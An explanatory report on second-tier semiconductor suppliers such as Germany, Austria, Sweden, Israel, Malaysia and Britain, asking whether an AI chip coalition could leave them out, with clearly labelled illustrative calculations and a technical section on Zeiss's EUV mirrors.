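# Second-tier semiconductor suppliers and whether an AI coalition can leave them out

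## Where these states sit in the making of an AI chip

Semiconductors, or chips, are small pieces of silicon that carry electrical circuits. An AI accelerator is a chip used for the very large amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Many accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed to draw images on screens, while others are designed almost entirely for AI. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimates that a single chip often takes more than 1,000 steps and crosses borders 70 times or more before it reaches a customer. *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that no single country can currently play every role in that chain.

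Governments have therefore begun to treat chips as a matter for alliances. An AI coalition is a group of states that act together on advanced AI by securing chip supply, denying chips to others, or counting and limiting chips. Pax Silica, which the United States launched with partner governments in December 2025, is one attempt to build such a coalition. Any AI coalition will want the states that dominate the industry. How it should treat a state that supplies one narrow input, such as the mirrors inside a Dutch machine or the engineers behind an American network switch, is much less clear.

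### The leading six and the second tier

Six states hold the largest positions in advanced chips. The United States leads in design, with 51% of the world total, according to the trade-press article *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (Evertiq, 2025). Taiwan leads in contract manufacturing. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026) puts Taiwan's share above 78%, though the figure comes from a book notice on a Taiwanese government website, and the government is an interested party. South Korea dominates high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. Japan supplies 26% of chipmaking equipment, second only to the United States. The Netherlands has ASML, the only company that builds machines for EUV lithography, which prints chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. China, the main target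 of American chip controls, is the largest market for chipmaking equipment, with about 40% of world demand, according to Financial News (2026).

Other studies group the countries differently. Khan and colleagues also count six "countries and regions", but one of them is Europe, so the Netherlands, Germany and Britain share a single column in their table of market shares. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* groups Britain and Germany with the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea as key allies and partners of the United States. *Pax Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, goes through the chain stage by stage and includes Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines and Mexico. *A Chip War Made in Germany?* (Germann, Rolf and colleagues, 2024) takes from the CSET study a list of eleven German firms in positions that China cannot fill for itself, but judges them less critical than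 their Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese and South Korean counterparts. That judgement supports leaving Germany out of the six, though only narrowly.

A second-tier holder is a state outside the leading six whose territory or firms supply a narrower input that is hard to replace. Some of these inputs are chokepoints, meaning that few suppliers provide them and buyers cannot replace them quickly. A large market share alone does not make an input a chokepoint, since competitors may be able to supply it within months.

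### From design to server

Designing an accelerator starts with a specification of what the chip must do, which engineers turn into a logical scheme and then a physical layout, checking that the result will work as planned. Because they have billions of transistors to place, they depend on electronic design automation (EDA) software. American firms lead this market, above all Synopsys and Cadence, but Germann and colleagues note that Germany's Siemens is one of the four companies that together own over 95% of it. Designers also license ready-made blocks from other companies. The best-known licensor is Britain's Arm, which owns an instruction set, the list of commands that a processor understands and that programmers write software for. Lin credited Arm with 43% of the market for licensed designs, based on data several years old. Khan and colleagues found that China's Huawei, whose Ascend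 910 accelerator was then competitive with leading chips, relied on designs licensed from Arm.

A chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc cut from a cylinder of very pure silicon. Japanese firms held 56% of the wafer market in 2019, the latest year for which Khan and colleagues give a breakdown, and Taiwanese, German and South Korean firms held most of the rest. The German producer, Siltronic, ranks fourth in the world. Nearly all factories for chips of 45 nanometres or below use wafers 300 millimetres across, and making the smoothest of these takes know-how that producers rarely write down. Japan also had 90% of sales of photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that hold a circuit pattern. Germany's Merck supplies specialty gases and other materials. Evertiq's newer totals put South Korea at 18% of all materials and Japan at only 12%, but such totals can hide a country's control of a single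 chemical that every advanced factory needs.

A photomask is a transparent plate that carries the pattern for one layer of one chip design. Japan made 53% of advanced masks and the United States 40% in the older data that Lin used. The machines that draw the masks also come mostly from Japan, but Sweden's Mycronic had 97% of the market for laser mask writers. Laser writers brought in $85 million in 2019, compared with $490 million for the electron-beam writers that do most of the drawing.

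In the factory, or fab, machines build up the circuit in layers. A deposition tool lays down a film. Another tool coats the film with photoresist, and a lithography machine shines light through the mask to print the pattern. An etching tool carves the pattern into the film, a polishing tool flattens the surface, and the cycle repeats, sometimes dozens of times.

Lithography is the most concentrated of these steps. Dutch firms had 79% of the market in 2024 and Japanese firms 17%, according to CSET. Chinese firms had not yet developed an EUV machine as of April 2026, according to Financial News. The Dutch firm ASML buys mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German. Zeiss is ASML's largest known supplier and accounts for more than a quarter of ASML's costs. These mirrors and lasers are nested inputs, meaning they reach chipmakers only inside another state's product. Zeiss also makes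 mask inspection and repair tools, which are not nested.

The United States is the main source of the other tools. Its firms held 61% of the deposition market in 2024 and 59% of the dry etching market, where Japan had 29% and China 11%. China's share of dry etching had grown by nine percentage points in five years, so these positions are less secure than the Dutch one. Austria stands out among second-tier states for EV Group, which had 83% of the market for wafer bonders and aligners in the older data. These machines join finished wafers to one another. Their market was worth $140 million in 2019, while sales of a single class of etching tool came to $6.5 billion.

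Taiwan's TSMC is the leading manufacturer of advanced processors for other companies. South Korea's Samsung and America's Intel are the other firms at or near the frontier. Second-tier states take part in this stage by hosting factories. Khan and colleagues noted in 2021 that Intel was building advanced capacity in Israel and Ireland. Evertiq's shares of wafer fabrication (17% each for Japan and South Korea, 10% for the United States, 8% for the European Union) cover old and simple chips as well as new ones, so they are weak evidence of where accelerators are made.

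An accelerator is of little use without fast memory. According to MacroPolo, only three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. None has its headquarters in a second-tier state.

Packaging and testing comes next. Workers and machines cut the finished wafer into chips, fit each one with electrical connections, enclose it and check that it works. This stage has the lowest barriers to entry, and because it needs a lot of labour, companies placed it in developing countries long ago. The Elcano Royal Institute lists China, Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Singapore and Mexico as its main locations.

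Advanced packaging, unlike ordinary packaging, joins processor and memory chips so closely that they work as one unit. AI accelerators depend on it. According to Khan and colleagues, it grew in importance because the number of transistors on a chip had risen exponentially for decades while the connections between processor and memory multiplied far more slowly, which delayed the movement of data between them. Taiwan is the main state at this step, through TSMC, which packages chips itself, and ASE, the largest packaging contractor. American firms sell 65% of the tools for advanced packaging, up 28 percentage points since 2019, although CSET's count leaves out the bonding machines that attach one chip to another. Israel's Camtek makes equipment that inspects chips during packaging, and Israeli and American firms hold most of that market. A government's stated share of world packaging is hard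 to interpret unless it specifies whether it means ordinary or advanced packaging.

Machines test the packaged chip. Japan's Advantest and America's Teradyne are the main makers of these machines for complex chips, and much of the testing happens at packaging sites, including those in Malaysia and Singapore.

Finally, technicians install the accelerators in servers and connect the servers, because large AI models need many chips at once. Nvidia, the American designer of the most widely used accelerators, also sells the networking equipment. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reports $215.9 Billion in FY 2026 Revenue* records a 142% rise in its networking revenue. Israel is the second-tier state at this step, because much of Nvidia's networking business grew out of Mellanox, an Israeli company that Nvidia bought in 2020 and whose engineers largely stayed in Israel.

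### Firms, plants and people

Germany, Malaysia and Israel all appear in this sequence, but their governments control different kinds of things. Zeiss is a German company, so the German government can require a licence for its exports or stop a foreign buyer from acquiring it. The United States may also be able to restrict such a firm's exports through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

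Malaysia's position rests largely on foreign-owned plants, as does much of Singapore's. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, a Nikkei Asia analysis, found that in 2025 China imported more chipmaking equipment from these two countries than from the United States, while American companies remained a vital source of advanced tools for Chinese buyers. A host government has real power over this trade because it runs customs, grants permits and can close a site. But the parent company keeps the technology and customers, and can eventually move the work elsewhere.

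Israel's asset is largely skilled people who work for a foreign company, Nvidia. The Israeli government can tax Nvidia and set rules for its exports, but if relations broke down, Nvidia would lose a team, which is hard to seize and slow to rebuild.

The categories overlap. Arm is a British company with a Japanese owner, so two governments have some claim on it. Israel has Camtek as well as Nvidia's engineers and Intel's plant.

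Market statistics obscure where these states sit in the supply chain, because most of them assign a company's sales to one country. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Advanced Semiconductor Supply Chain Dataset*, which CSET's researchers maintain, would count a French company's output as French even if it did all its manufacturing in Asia. Firms headquartered in the United States had 28% of packaging and testing in 2019, while Evertiq puts the share of capacity on American soil at 3% for late 2025. The years differ, but the gap is mostly due to the 28% counting companies that Washington can regulate, wherever their plants are.

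### How CSET mapped the chain

Much of what analysts write about chokepoints draws on the study by Khan, Mann and Peterson. They divided the supply chain into segments, down to items as small as wafer-marking lasers, and for each one recorded the market size, the leading firms, each country's share by firm headquarters and a rating of Chinese firms' capabilities. Most of the data were for 2019.

A country's overall score is the average of its market shares in each segment of the supply chain, weighted by the value that segment adds. The weights come from the $444.5 billion of chip sales in 2019, split among design, fabrication, and packaging and testing. Subtracting what firms in each part paid for software, tools and materials gives the value added by each segment. The United States scored 39%, South Korea 16%, Japan 14%, Taiwan 12%, Europe 11%, China 6%, and all other countries together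 2%.

That score is close to useless for judging a second-tier state. Licensed designs carried a weight of 0.9%, so Arm's 43% of that market adds only about 0.4 percentage points to Europe's total. A coalition that ranked partners by added value would drop Britain, even though most of the world's smartphone processors are based on Arm's designs.

They also used "chokepoint" more narrowly than it is used above, to mean items necessary for advanced chips that only the United States and its allies produced and that China could not. This definition treats the allies as a single group. It shows where they could put pressure on China, but not whether they could manage without one of their own members.

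In July 2025 the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer* replaced most of the 2019 figures with 2024 ones and added shares for individual companies, though some inputs still rely on data from 2019 or 2022. It rates a market as most concentrated when one country's firms hold more than 75%. It assigns each company to the home country of its ultimate parent, which can change the state an input is credited to. The 2021 table gave Europe none of the EDA market, although Siemens of Germany already owned Mentor Graphics, one of the main suppliers. Applied strictly, the newer rule would count that business as German and Arm as Japanese. CSET cautions that market share lags behind technical progress and should not be used to judge what a particular company can build.

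### What a coalition may want

How much any of these holdings matters depends on the coalition's aim. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a companion to the CSET study, sets out two policy aims: security of supply, and the security benefits of China's dependence on foreign chips. An outsider that sells to everyone does no harm to a coalition that wants secure supply, because the goods keep arriving. It becomes a problem if the coalition wants to deny chips to a rival, because it can sell the rival what the members have stopped selling.

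A third possible aim is to count AI chips, or to limit how many anyone may have. Members would then need to know how many chips leave the factories and where they go. A state that many chips pass through could matter to such a scheme even if buyers could replace everything it makes.

The table sets out the main second-tier inputs in the order of production.

| Holder | Input | Owner of the firm | Stage of production |
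|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Processor designs and instruction set (Arm) | Japanese | Design |
| Germany | Chip-design software (Siemens EDA) | German | Design |
| Germany | 300-millimetre wafers (Siltronic) | German | Wafers |
| Germany | Specialty gases and materials (Merck) | German | Chemicals |
| Sweden | Laser mask writers (Mycronic) | Swedish | Masks |
| Germany | Mirrors for EUV machines (Zeiss), nested | German | Lithography |
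| Germany | Lasers for EUV machines (Trumpf), nested | German | Lithography |
| Austria | Wafer bonders and aligners (EV Group) | Austrian | Other tools |
| Malaysia, Singapore | Chipmaking tools shipped from local sites | Partly American | Other tools |
| Israel, Ireland | Fabrication plants (Intel) | American | Fabrication |
| Israel | Packaging inspection tools (Camtek) | Israeli | Packaging |
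| Malaysia, Singapore | Packaging and testing plants | Largely foreign, some local | Packaging and testing |
| Israel | Networking engineers (Nvidia) | American | Networking |

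## How to judge whether a coalition can leave a state out

The inputs in the table above differ too much for a single ranking to show which holders a coalition needs. It is more useful to ask the same six questions about each state, in this order:

1. Does frontier AI hardware need the input?
2. What share of supply does the state hold, and how much could other suppliers add at once?
3. How long would it take to replace the input, and how long would stocks last?
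4. Who can legally stop or permit the sale?
5. Would the state withhold the input, sell it to a target in the members' place, or let controlled goods pass through its territory?
6. Can the coalition secure the input without admitting the state?

A coalition that only wants secure supply can often stop early, because it has no reason to admit a state for an input that frontier hardware does not need or that others can supply within weeks. A coalition that wants to deny chips to a rival must go on to question 5, and one that wants to count chips must also ask how many pass through the state.

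### Need, share and time

A coalition needs an input if production would stop or slow without it. The input's price matters much less. If a chemical makes up 1% of the cost of an accelerator, doubling its price raises the accelerator's cost by 1%, while running out of it may halt the factory. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also concludes that across AI's whole supply chain, from minerals to models, the danger at a chokepoint is losing the input rather than paying more for it.

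Some suppliers with very large market shares fail this test. SÜSS MicroTec, a German toolmaker, has 85% of the market for mask aligners, which attach the photomask to the wafer. Germann and colleagues cite CSET's judgement that these machines lack strategic importance because they are less precise than the scanners that print advanced chips. They also cite a 2024 press report that a Chinese quantum chip had been made with mask aligners, so a coalition worried about quantum computers might consider the machines important.

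Other inputs are easy to miss because they are parts of the products chipmakers buy. Akimitsu notes that measured exposure to foreign shocks understates true exposure, since buyers overlook links further up the chain. A government that asks its chipmakers what they buy will hear about Dutch machines but perhaps not about the German mirrors inside them.

For question 2, the market must include only things buyers can swap for one another. Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100, high-bandwidth memory 4,174 and cloud computing 1,410.

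These scores help find inputs that deserve a closer look, but they cannot show whether a coalition can leave a state out. A market in which one firm has a 90% share scores at least 8,100, whether its rivals could double their production next week or would need five years. The answer depends on spare capacity, meaning the output that existing suppliers could add at once and at the quality buyers need, so an idle plant that packages simple chips for cars does not count as spare capacity for AI accelerators.

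Replacement time is how long buyers would need to get an equivalent input elsewhere, at the volume and quality they require. It depends partly on why supply is concentrated. Akimitsu found that for every mineral with reported reserves, refining is more concentrated than the deposits. One country produces almost all gallium, a metal that is a by-product of aluminium ores and has no deposits of its own. The concentration comes from where companies built the plants, so other states could change it with money and time. Skills that only a few teams have are likely to take longer to copy than a refinery.

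### When each chip uses up some of the input

Chemicals, wafers and packaging services go into every chip, so a shortage reduces output directly. A simple formula gives the size of the loss:

lost output = (share − spare capacity elsewhere) × (replacement time − stocks)

Here "stocks" means the number of months that stockpiles can fill the gap. The loss is zero if spare capacity is larger than the state's share, or if stocks last longer than replacement takes.

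In a hypothetical case, a state supplies 13% of an input and suppliers elsewhere could add 5% at once, which leaves a gap of 8%. Replacement takes 12 months and stocks cover the first two, so the gap lasts ten months. The loss is 8% of ten months' output, or 0.8 months of total output.

Small changes in the assumptions can change the loss a good deal. If replacement takes 24 months, the loss rises to about 1.8 months. If new supply arrives evenly over the 12 months instead of all at the end, the loss falls to about a third of a month. The assumption about stocks matters most. Companies usually count stock in months of their own normal use, so two months of stock across the whole industry would cover an 8% gap for 25 months if buyers shared it. But buyers are more likely to keep what they have, in which case the factories that relied on the lost supplier run out first. The formula is based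 on this more cautious assumption.

An industry-wide average may hide a severe loss for one company. An accelerator designer whose only packaging site is in the state left out could lose nearly all its output for months while industry output falls by 8%. Before relying on the average, a coalition should check whether the companies it cares about most all use the same supplier.

### When the input builds capacity

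An EUV mirror goes into a machine that will make chips for years. If deliveries of new machines stop, the machines already in the factories keep running, so the coalition loses growth in chip output rather than current output.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that capacity would have grown by 20% a year but now stays flat. After one year, planned capacity is 1.2 times the starting level, so actual capacity is about 17% below plan. After three years, planned capacity is 1.2³, or about 1.73, times the starting level, and actual capacity is about 42% below plan.

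Old machines also need spare parts and service engineers. If these come from the same state, some existing capacity will be lost too. The last column of the table assumes a loss of 5% a year, which is also an invented figure.

| Years after the cut-off | Shortfall with no new machines | Shortfall if 5% of old capacity also fails each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 21% |
| 2 | 31% | 37% |
| 3 | 42% | 50% |

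Even without failures, the lost growth over three years adds up to about a year of output at the starting rate. That is far more than the 0.8 months in the first example, even though output doesn't fall on the first day. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the second case assumes that no other supplier can provide any new machines. If half of the new machines still arrived, growth would fall to 10% a year and the shortfall after three years would be 23%. Machines already on their way would postpone the loss, and so would engineers who get more chips out of the old ones.

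When a coalition stops selling machines to a rival, the rival keeps its existing capacity. If the rival bought heavily in advance, it may notice little effect for a year or two. Withholding parts and servicing takes effect sooner.

### Who can stop the sale

These sums show how much damage a cut-off would do, but not whether a government could order one. The best-known account of that question is by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), who argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global networks of money, data and goods spread power unevenly. Businesses gain from joining the network everyone else uses, so traffic gathers at a few hubs, and states with authority over those hubs gain power over everyone who depends on them.

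A state that controls a hub can use it in two ways. In what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, the state watches what passes through the hub. Before the First World War, Britain's position in shipping, finance and insurance let its planners see where strategic goods were going. A coalition that wanted to count chips would be seeking similar information. In the chokepoint effect, the state limits others' use of the hub or shuts them out.

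A state can use a chokepoint only if there are one or a few hubs that users cannot easily avoid. The state also needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies that can order the hub's owner to cut somebody off. If the hubs lie in several states, those states have to act together.

Two cases show why the legal conditions matter. SWIFT, the messaging service for international bank payments, has its headquarters near Brussels and by 2016 served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The European Union had jurisdiction, but its powers over finance were fragmented, and it could control SWIFT only when its members, prodded by the United States, agreed unanimously on sanctions. The United States had plenty of authority to collect data from its internet companies, but it had no institutions to make them cut other countries out of the network.

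Farrell and Newman drew their evidence from finance and the internet, and they mention supply chains only briefly. A payment network is valuable because thousands of banks use it, so a challenger has to persuade many of them to move. A challenger in lithography mirrors needs only one willing customer, but it also has to be able to make the mirrors, which is harder. Farrell and Newman's points about jurisdiction and institutions therefore apply to chips better than their explanation of why hubs last.

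They also wrote that only the United States and a few others, such as the European Union and increasingly China, could profit from weaponised interdependence, though other states might still play "a disruptive role". That role fits many second-tier holders, because a government may be unable to build a strategy around one input but still able to delay its delivery.

Stopping a sale is also legally easier than guaranteeing one. If a factory is in one country, its owner is in a second and its machines come from a third, any of the three governments may be able to block a shipment, but a buyer can be sure of it only if all three allow it. A coalition can therefore sometimes deny chips by working with only the friendliest government, but to secure supply it also has to consider the least friendly one.

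Question 4 requires looking at both where a company has its headquarters and where its plants are, and people often look at only one. Germann and colleagues found that Merck, the German supplier of chipmaking materials, has 64% of its long-term assets in the United States and 12% in Germany. Two of its four specialty-gas plants are in the United States and two are in South Korea. When news broke in 2023 that Berlin might restrict exports of chip chemicals, one industry expert objected that most of the relevant production did not involve Germany, or even Europe. Berlin still has authority over the parent company, but a German export licence covers much less of Merck's business than the location of its headquarters suggests.

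A host government does not necessarily control what a foreign-owned plant on its soil produces. If the government seized the site, the owner could stop sending designs, engineers and spare parts.

### Why market share is a poor measure of power

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that a supplier's power grows much faster than its market share as it nears full control of an input. Treating a share of the market as an equal share of power is therefore a mistake, though a common one. A state with 95% of an input can dictate terms because its customers have almost nowhere else to go, but at 85% they have real options. They think an alternative provider with only 10% of the market is enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure. Their formal model in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, which they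 apply mainly to financial services, implies that a country can become much safer by diversifying a few key inputs.

This makes even small outsiders look dangerous to a denial coalition if they backfill, meaning they take over the sales its members have given up. But the 10% figure does not carry over directly from finance to chipmaking, because a toolmaker has to build every machine it sells, while a payment system can add a customer at little cost.

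The size of the target matters too. An outsider that makes 10% of the world's chipmaking tools could fully supply a country that normally buys 5% of them. If it sent all its tools to a country that normally buys 40%, roughly China's share of demand, that country would still lack three-quarters of its usual supply. The outsider would weaken the coalition's restrictions more if it could expand quickly, or if it made the tools the target could not make for itself.

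Diversion means sending controlled goods through a third country to a forbidden buyer. A state's market share does not indicate its diversion risk, because even a state that makes no semiconductor products can become a route for smuggled chips if it has a busy port and lax customs checks.

Using a chokepoint also gives buyers a reason to escape it. Farrell and Newman raise this objection to their own theory. After Washington moved to cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers, they write, Beijing appears to have reconsidered its dependence on foreign chipmakers. When Western governments threatened to exclude Russia from SWIFT, Russia began looking for other ways to pay. They thought the United States had most to fear from its allies, because Europeans control important hubs or could build rivals to them. By June 2025, according to *The Weaponized World Economy* in *Foreign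 Affairs*, others were beginning to use chokepoints against the United States.

Newer research supports the objection. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms had responded to American chip controls by spending more on research. *Trade and industrial policy in supply chains*, a study of China's 2010 restrictions on rare earths, concludes that such restrictions can spur enough innovation among foreign buyers to help the industries they were meant to hurt. Gholz and Hughes (2021) examine the same episode in *Market structure and economic sanctions* and argue that estimates of the cost of sanctions are unreliable if they ignore how the market adjusts.

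The weight of the objection depends on how quickly the input can be replaced and how far ahead the coalition is planning. Farrell and Newman themselves expect networks to resist change in the short to medium term. If a rival needs ten years to replace a tool and the coalition only cares about the next three, the prospect of a substitute is no reason to avoid a cut-off. But if buyers can replace an input in 18 months, the coalition may lose its leverage almost as soon as the cut-off begins. Second-tier suppliers have a similar reason for restraint, because they would risk losing their best customers for good if they withheld an input for political reasons.

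### Whether the supplier would go along

A sole supplier may not be willing to cooperate with a coalition. SÜSS MicroTec describes itself as the only provider of photomask cleaners qualified for 3-nanometre chips. In 2023 German authorities held up its exports to China. The company then decided to expand in Taiwan, and it has been looking to replace its American suppliers so that US rules will not cut it off from Chinese customers. Germann and colleagues see this as a way around the controls, although the company attributes the Taiwanese expansion to record demand from the AI boom.

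They found similar resistance at two much larger firms. Siemens kept two Chinese distributors, which had reportedly resold its engineering software to universities with military ties, until Washington put them on its trade blacklist in June 2023. Merck is investing in a new Chinese site and wants to buy fewer raw materials from the United States. All three companies complied with American law, but none offered the voluntary restraint that firms in Japan and South Korea had often shown.

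Direct sales are an unconvincing explanation, since China accounted for only 13% of Merck's revenue and 12% of Siemens's. Germann and colleagues point to the German car industry instead. All three firms supply Infineon, which makes chips for cars and earns 32% of its revenue in China, and German carmakers would be easy targets for Chinese retaliation. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from a map of who supplies whom, not from records of how the companies made their decisions.

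Clayton and colleagues' findings are more reassuring. In the company reports they analysed, Western firms mostly said they were complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. The two findings are compatible, because a firm can truthfully report that it complies while it moves production to a place with looser rules. They suggest that question 5 needs separate answers for the government and the firm, because a friendly government may have an exporter that is reluctant to comply, and a firm that wants to keep its American customers may comply more than its government would like.

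### What admission is worth

If the risk is serious, the coalition can admit the state, but it can also sign long-term contracts, pay for a second source or build up stocks. A powerful member may also be able to restrict the supplier directly through export rules that apply abroad. In a separate conference paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger compare pressure on firms with pressure on governments. Pressing a firm works well when complying is a small burden for the firm and a large benefit to the state that demands it. Pressing the government loses some of that advantage, but a government can influence domestic firms that the outside power cannot.

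Stockpiling an input can be cheap. In the first invented case, filling the 8% gap for ten more months takes extra stock equal to 0.8 months of the industry's normal use of the input. If the input makes up 1% of production costs, that stock costs less than 1% of one month's production costs, plus storage. Stockpiling does not help with photoresists, which have a limited shelf life, or with packaging, which is a service. For those, the coalition would have to store finished chips or pay for spare plants.

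Admitting a state also has drawbacks. The new member may want money, access to chips or exemptions from the coalition's rules. Each extra government can slow decisions, as the EU's need for unanimity over SWIFT showed. More officials will also know which sales the coalition plans to stop next, and if those plans leak, the target has time to stockpile.

Members also notice whether the leader accepts the limits it asks of them. Writing about Pax Silica for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Christopher Cytera criticised Washington for letting Nvidia sell H200 accelerators to China, in return for a 25% fee, while asking its partners to coordinate their export controls. A state that gives up Chinese sales under those conditions will probably ask for more in return. Cytera also thought political alignment had counted for more than technology in the choice of members, which suggests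 a government may value admission for reasons unrelated to supply.

To set the benefit against the price, a coalition has to estimate how much membership would change the state's behaviour:

value of admission = (risk of a cut-off outside − risk inside) × loss from a cut-off

Suppose, again using invented figures, that the risk over three years is 10% if the state stays outside and 4% if it joins. For the input with a possible loss of 0.8 months, admitting the state saves an expected 0.05 months of output, or about a day and a half. For the machines whose absence would cost a year of output, it saves about three weeks. Nobody can estimate such risks precisely, but the state supplying the first input would be worth admitting for that input alone only if it asked for very little, while the state supplying the machines could reasonably ask for a lot.

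A denial coalition can use the same formula if it counts the supply the target would regain through backfilling or diversion instead of lost output. Whatever its aim, a coalition should not pay more for a state's membership than the cheapest reliable alternative would cost.

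## Germany, Austria and Switzerland: parts for the machines that print chips

The German mirrors and lasers inside Dutch lithography machines are probably the second-tier inputs that would take longest to replace. Austria and Switzerland supply less well-known equipment to the chip factories that use these machines: machines that draw photomasks, and valves that hold a vacuum. How much a coalition needs any of these inputs depends on the physics of EUV machines, which is why some of their parts have only one supplier.

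### How an EUV machine prints a pattern

A lithography machine shrinks the pattern on a mask and projects it onto a wafer. The finest detail it can print follows from a standard formula in optics:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k is a factor that engineers have reduced to about 0.3. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. The best of these are immersion machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer. This raises the aperture to 1.35 and allows features of about 43 nanometres. An EUV machine has a much smaller aperture, 0.33, but its 13.5-nanometre light lowers the limit to about 12 nanometres. ASML's newest "High-NA" machines have an aperture of 0.55 and a limit of about 7 nanometres. A factory with only DUV machines can print finer patterns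 than the formula suggests by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and adds errors.

EUV light is hard to make. Inside a vacuum vessel, a nozzle shoots droplets of molten tin, each about 30 micrometres across. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a far stronger pulse from Trumpf's carbon-dioxide laser turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma gives off light at around 13.5 nanometres. The process repeats tens of thousands of times a second. According to *EUV lithography enablers land German Future Prize* (2020), an article on the trade site optics.org, using two pulses was the key to a light source that many people had doubted would ever work.

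A bowl-shaped mirror, the collector, gathers the light and focuses it through a small opening. More mirrors shape the beam and direct it onto the mask, which is a mirror with a pattern of absorbing material on top. Another six mirrors shrink the pattern and project it onto the wafer, where the light changes the photoresist.

The machine uses mirrors throughout because glass absorbs EUV light. Air absorbs it too, so its whole path is in a vacuum. Even polished metal reflects almost none of the EUV light that hits it head-on, so Zeiss coats each mirror with 40 to 50 pairs of thin layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary between layers reflects a little light. If each pair is about half a wavelength thick, or 7 nanometres, the reflected waves reinforce one another and the mirror reflects about 70% of the light. The Fraunhofer Institute in Jena, which is partly state-funded, helped develop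 the coatings.

### How much light reaches the wafer

If ten mirrors in a row each reflect 70% of the light that reaches them, 0.7¹⁰ of the light gets through, or about 2.8%. If 600 watts enter this chain, about 17 watts come out. The number of mirrors varies with the model, and the mask also absorbs some light, but ten is a fair approximation.

The losses multiply, so slightly worse mirrors deliver much less light. The last column below shows how strong the source would have to be to deliver the same 17 watts.

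| Reflectivity of each mirror | Light left after ten mirrors | Source power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% | 600 W |
| 69% | 2.4% | 690 W |
| 65% | 1.3% | 1,260 W |
| 60% | 0.6% | 2,800 W |

A rival with 65% mirrors would thus need more than twice the light. The *Strategic report* in ASML's 2025 annual report describes the 1,000-watt source that the company demonstrated in April 2025 as the first of its kind, so even the strongest known source would not close the gap. A manufacturer could instead accept a slower machine. This would be ruinous for a company that competes on cost, but a government that wants advanced chips at any price might tolerate it.

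The mirrors must also be extremely smooth. By a common rule in optics, the Maréchal criterion, an image stays sharp if the typical error in the light wave is below one-fourteenth of the wavelength, which for EUV is just under a nanometre. A bump on a mirror counts twice, because the light travels to the surface and back. If six projection mirrors share the allowance and their errors are independent, the typical error on each surface can be no more than:

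13.5 ÷ 14 ÷ (2 × √6) ≈ 0.2 nanometres

That is roughly the width of a silicon atom, and chipmakers need even smaller errors. For 193-nanometre light the same rule allows errors 14 times as large, so a company that makes good DUV lenses may still be far from able to make EUV mirrors. It would also need instruments that can measure such small errors before it could polish them away.

### Zeiss and its only customer

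In its accounts, ASML (2025) calls Carl Zeiss SMT, the semiconductor arm of Zeiss, its "single supplier" of optical columns, the complete sets of optics inside its machines. ASML is also the only customer. Zeiss can make the columns only in limited numbers, and only at its plants in Oberkochen and Wetzlar. According to ASML's annual report, Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography systems ASML can build. ASML says it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business if Zeiss stopped supplying optics for a long period.

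This warning seems accurate, even though listed companies have legal reasons to describe their risks at their worst. Nobody else sells optics for production EUV machines. ASML also depends on Zeiss for its DUV machines, because Zeiss is its sole supplier of lenses as well as mirrors, but buyers of DUV machines could at least buy from Nikon in Japan.

ASML owns 24.9% of the holding company above Zeiss SMT, just under the quarter that often gives a shareholder a veto over major decisions in German companies. It also lends Zeiss SMT money, and its loans receivable, which include this loan, rose from €1.46 billion to €1.92 billion during 2025. The Carl Zeiss Foundation owns all of the parent company, Carl Zeiss AG (ZEISS, 2026), so a foreign buyer could not gain control by buying shares on the stock market.

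Zeiss SMT's revenue rose 23% to €5.055 billion in the year to September 2025, according to the Russian-language news item *Zeiss расширяет производство сложнейшей оптики, без которой невозможен выпуск 2-нанометровых чипов* (Dexter, 2026). That is about 42% of the Zeiss group's revenue. Some of it comes from mask tools sold to other customers, but only ASML buys the optical columns. If deliveries to ASML stopped, Zeiss would immediately lose the income from the columns and could not replace it elsewhere.

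Zeiss is adding about 25,000 square metres of space at Oberkochen for production and related work. Construction began in May 2022, and staff moved into the first new building, an office block, in July 2026. The other buildings will open in stages. Zeiss calls this the biggest ramp-up in the history of its chip business, with six large construction projects under way at once. According to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*, Oberkochen and Wetzlar are the only two places in the world that can build these columns. A new factory at Wetzlar, with around 150 employees, will help less with EUV because Zeiss planned it mainly for DUV systems (Zeiss, 2024).

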